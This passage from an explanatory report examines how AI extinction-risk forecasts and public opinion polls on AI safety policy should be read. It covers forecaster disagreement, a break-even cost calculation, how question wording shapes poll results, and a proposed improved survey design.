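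A later project by the institute brought together 22 people, half from each side of the debate over AI risk, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Hardly anyone changed their estimate, and learning the answer to the most informative question about events before 2030 would have been expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were closer on other questions. Both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%.

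Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The sceptics' jump from 0.1% to 30% also partly reflects the wider definition, which included disasters that people would survive. Still, without numbers, the debate could easily have given the impression that the sceptics thought AI was harmless.

Karger concedes that nobody knows how best to elicit very small probabilities, and that a policymaker will struggle to act on a "black box number" from strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view on the second point, and praise the tournament for publishing forecasters' reasoning.

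A government that declines to estimate a risk must still decide how much to spend on it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) respond to the proposal that governments should make institutions robust against all shocks instead of estimating the chance of each. They argue that preparing for everything is expensive, so governments must set priorities, which requires at least a tacit estimate of how likely each risk is.

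In an invented example, a country of 100 million people considers a $1 billion safety programme that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. The government values each life at $10 million. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the programme is worth

0.1 × *p* × 100 million × $10 million = *p* × $100 trillion,

leaving aside how far in the future the deaths might be. It pays for itself if *p* is above 1 in 100,000. A government that rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were lower, unless it doubts that the programme would work or has better uses for the money.

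This break-even calculation also shows when the dispute between forecasters matters. The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Both are far above the break-even probability of 1 in 100,000, so an official could approve the programme without deciding who was right. If the programme cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability would be 1%, and the programme would be worth funding on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in this case, because an expensive policy would depend on a number that nobody can check.

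The assumption that the programme cuts the risk by a tenth is also a guess, and surveys of extinction risk rarely include questions about how much a policy would reduce it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, but a single probability of doom may or may not already assume that someone will act. Another reader thought that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI would increase it.

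### Can a track record settle it?

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score and could hide a modest link. But the results give officials no reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 0.38% to one of 3%, or the reverse.

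Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who did use the numbers to prefer the superforecasters'. But superforecasters later proved no more accurate overall than the experts, and worse at predicting progress in AI. On four AI questions, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. One outcome was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Individually, members of neither group beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

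Both sides support forecasts that can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on developments 6 to 24 months away, but treats extending such methods to long horizons as an unsolved problem. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

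### Are policy preferences steadier?

Officials can't learn the size of the risk from polls, but they might learn what people want done about it. In focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious found that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch". Participants' belief in catastrophe, however, depended on which script they heard. The findings are limited because the scripts argued for safety rules and a few focus groups can't represent the public.

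Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide better evidence in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, based on a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, so the effect of each feature could be measured separately. The proposals differed in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, left control to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

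Overall, respondents chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The preference was about the same for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. It appeared in all seven countries, although in China it could have been due to chance. Left-right ideology made no difference.

However, people who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg expect this preference to change as people experience AI's effects, much as attitudes to nuclear power have responded to events. Policy preferences may be steadier than stated probabilities because a change of response scale can't move them by a factor of 750,000, but an AI disaster could still change them.

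Support for moderate rules has also stayed high from one poll to the next. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A year later, 86% told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards even if development slowed. The questions covered different policies, so the six-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that support rose.

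Support for a complete halt varies much more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. In September 2026, after many more public warnings, Politico's pollster found 48% in favour of a pause and Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of stopping. The warnings are unlikely to have made people less cautious, so differences between the questions probably account for most of the gap.

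### The policy questions of September 2026

| Poll | What respondents were choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | What US AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Politico/Public First | Pause because AI is "good enough", to reduce risks, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
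| Politico/Public First | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries | Split |

Quinnipiac let respondents say they wanted to slow AI development, while Politico's pause question asked them to choose between pausing and continuing, or decline to choose. This probably explains why more people favoured a pause in Politico's poll than a stop in Quinnipiac's. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner could accurately report from Quinnipiac's question that 30% of Americans want to stop developing powerful AI or that 77% want to stop or slow it.

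In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported AI safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of the same respondents wanted development to slow or stop, so most of them would have seen the slowdown as a benefit rather than a drawback. The 86% is therefore evidence that few people object to safety standards, but it does not measure what they would give up for them.

More people recognise falling behind China as a drawback. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if other countries such as China took the lead. In that survey, 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible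 development.

The polls had different samples, but the wording alone could account for much of the reversal. Fox News mentioned China as a reason to go fast and gave no drawback of being careful, while Public First mentioned China as a drawback of the responsible option. When Politico included falling behind in its question, respondents were split, according to the report quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

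Landymore reports that Trump voters favoured a pause over continuing by 44% to 40%, and Harris voters by 58% to 28%. Even if the sample of 2,064 included 800 Trump voters, the margin of error on their 4-point difference would be about 6 points, so the poll can't show whether more Trump voters favoured a pause or continuing.

### Support that costs the respondent nothing

Poll respondents can approve of a safety standard without giving anything up. In October 2026, about eight in ten US adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. A government may have to sacrifice one of these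 goals for another.

People are less likely to support policies they might have to pay for. Public First found majority support for labelling AI-generated content and making AI companies legally liable, but more people considered a new tax on the use of AI models a bad idea than a good one. The same was true of only two other policies, more government funding for AI research and a ban on new research.

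The Argument's June 2026 poll found support for a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm, but respondents may not have thought about the cost. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that it matters a great deal whether people have an income of $15,000 or $50,000 in mind.

Only 6% of the voters in that poll put AI among their top two issues. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, so even voters who care about it may not know whom to reward. An official can reasonably read 86% support as a sign that safety standards would meet little public resistance, but not as a sign that voters will punish a politician who blocks them.

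### How campaigners use the polls

Groups that want stricter rules often commission polls and publicise the results. The AI Policy Institute, for example, describes its work as informing policymakers, the media and the public. Its survey *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would object to an off switch unless the question gave them a reason to.

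Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI and halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a Data for Progress poll agreed with the proposal. That figure covers both the ban and the temporary halt, so it can't show how many voters want each one. Common Dreams also cited Politico's 63% alongside Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place, but that figure measures how many people saw at least a moderate risk, not how many wanted to slow down.

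Opponents of a slowdown can use the same Politico poll. President Trump argues that slowing down would help China, and Politico's second article on the poll stressed that many Americans, particularly Trump's voters, wanted to keep the US lead. Public First's finding that 43% favored staying at the frontier is even more useful to them. Each side can support its position without misquoting anyone by choosing a question that includes its own argument.

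Campaign research can also shape later polls. Engagious recommends that campaigners begin with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, move on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then discuss future catastrophe and regulation. If a pollster asked questions in that order, the poll would measure people's responses to a well-designed argument, which may be far from what they think on an ordinary day.

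### Eight questions to ask about a figure

Pollsters warn about some of these problems. Fox News tells readers that question wording and order, as well as sampling error, can influence its results. Officials can check a figure by asking eight questions, applied here to Quinnipiac's 73%.

| Question | Quinnipiac's 73% |
|---|---|
| What was the exact wording? | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which asks only about a possible threat |
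| What was the time horizon? | None beyond the word "future" |
| What was the response scale? | Four levels of concern, with no probabilities |
| What other options did people have? | No other threats to compare with AI, and about 2% gave no answer |
| Who was in the sample? | US adults in a national poll |
| Which average or total is it? | 38% very concerned plus 35% somewhat concerned |
| Who paid for it and why? | A university poll, run with its schools of computing and business, and not a campaign |
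| Is there a trend? | Quinnipiac compared a question on daily life with March 2026, but not this one |

Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons or blackmail users, and 63% said yes. The wording is a weakness because anyone who accepted one of the examples had to agree, though other polls are worded worse. The sponsor is a point in the figure's favour.

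An official can say that in September 2026, after prominent warnings, 73% of US adults said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might one day threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The figures don't show that these adults expect extinction, soon or eventually, that concern has risen, or that they would vote on the issue.

### A better survey

A pollster could answer most of these objections in one study. It would survey about 3,200 adults invited at random from a list of addresses. Before mentioning AI, it would ask them to name, in their own words, the most serious problems facing the world in the future.

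The survey would then ask how likely human extinction is, with "don't know" as an option. For each respondent, the pollster would randomly choose whether the question named AI as the cause, whether it specified 2050 or gave no date, and whether it asked for a percentage or odds. If these three choices were independent, every comparison could use the whole sample, with about 1,600 people on each side. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in a result near 50%, before allowing for weighting.

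Separate questions would cover how bad the outcome would be, how concerned respondents are and whether they think governments could prevent it. Karger and colleagues recommend checking forecasts for logical consistency when nobody can check their accuracy. The pollster could count how many people rated extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from any cause. The questions for this check should come last so that they can't influence answers to the randomised version.

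To measure support for a policy, the pollster could adapt Lundgren and Tallberg's paired proposals and add drawbacks that respondents would feel. One proposal might require independent safety tests, delay new AI medicines by two years and raise household bills by $100 a year. The other might require no tests, cause no delay and leave bills unchanged. Randomly varying the delay and the increase in bills would show how much support a safety rule loses as they grow. A similar exercise with pairs of candidates who differ on AI, taxes and healthcare would show whether a candidate's position on AI could change a vote.

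The pollster would interview the same people again a month later and repeat the core questions in the same words every few months, so that a baseline exists before the next AI incident. It would also decide before the first interview which answers to combine in the headline figure, and publish every question in the order people saw it.
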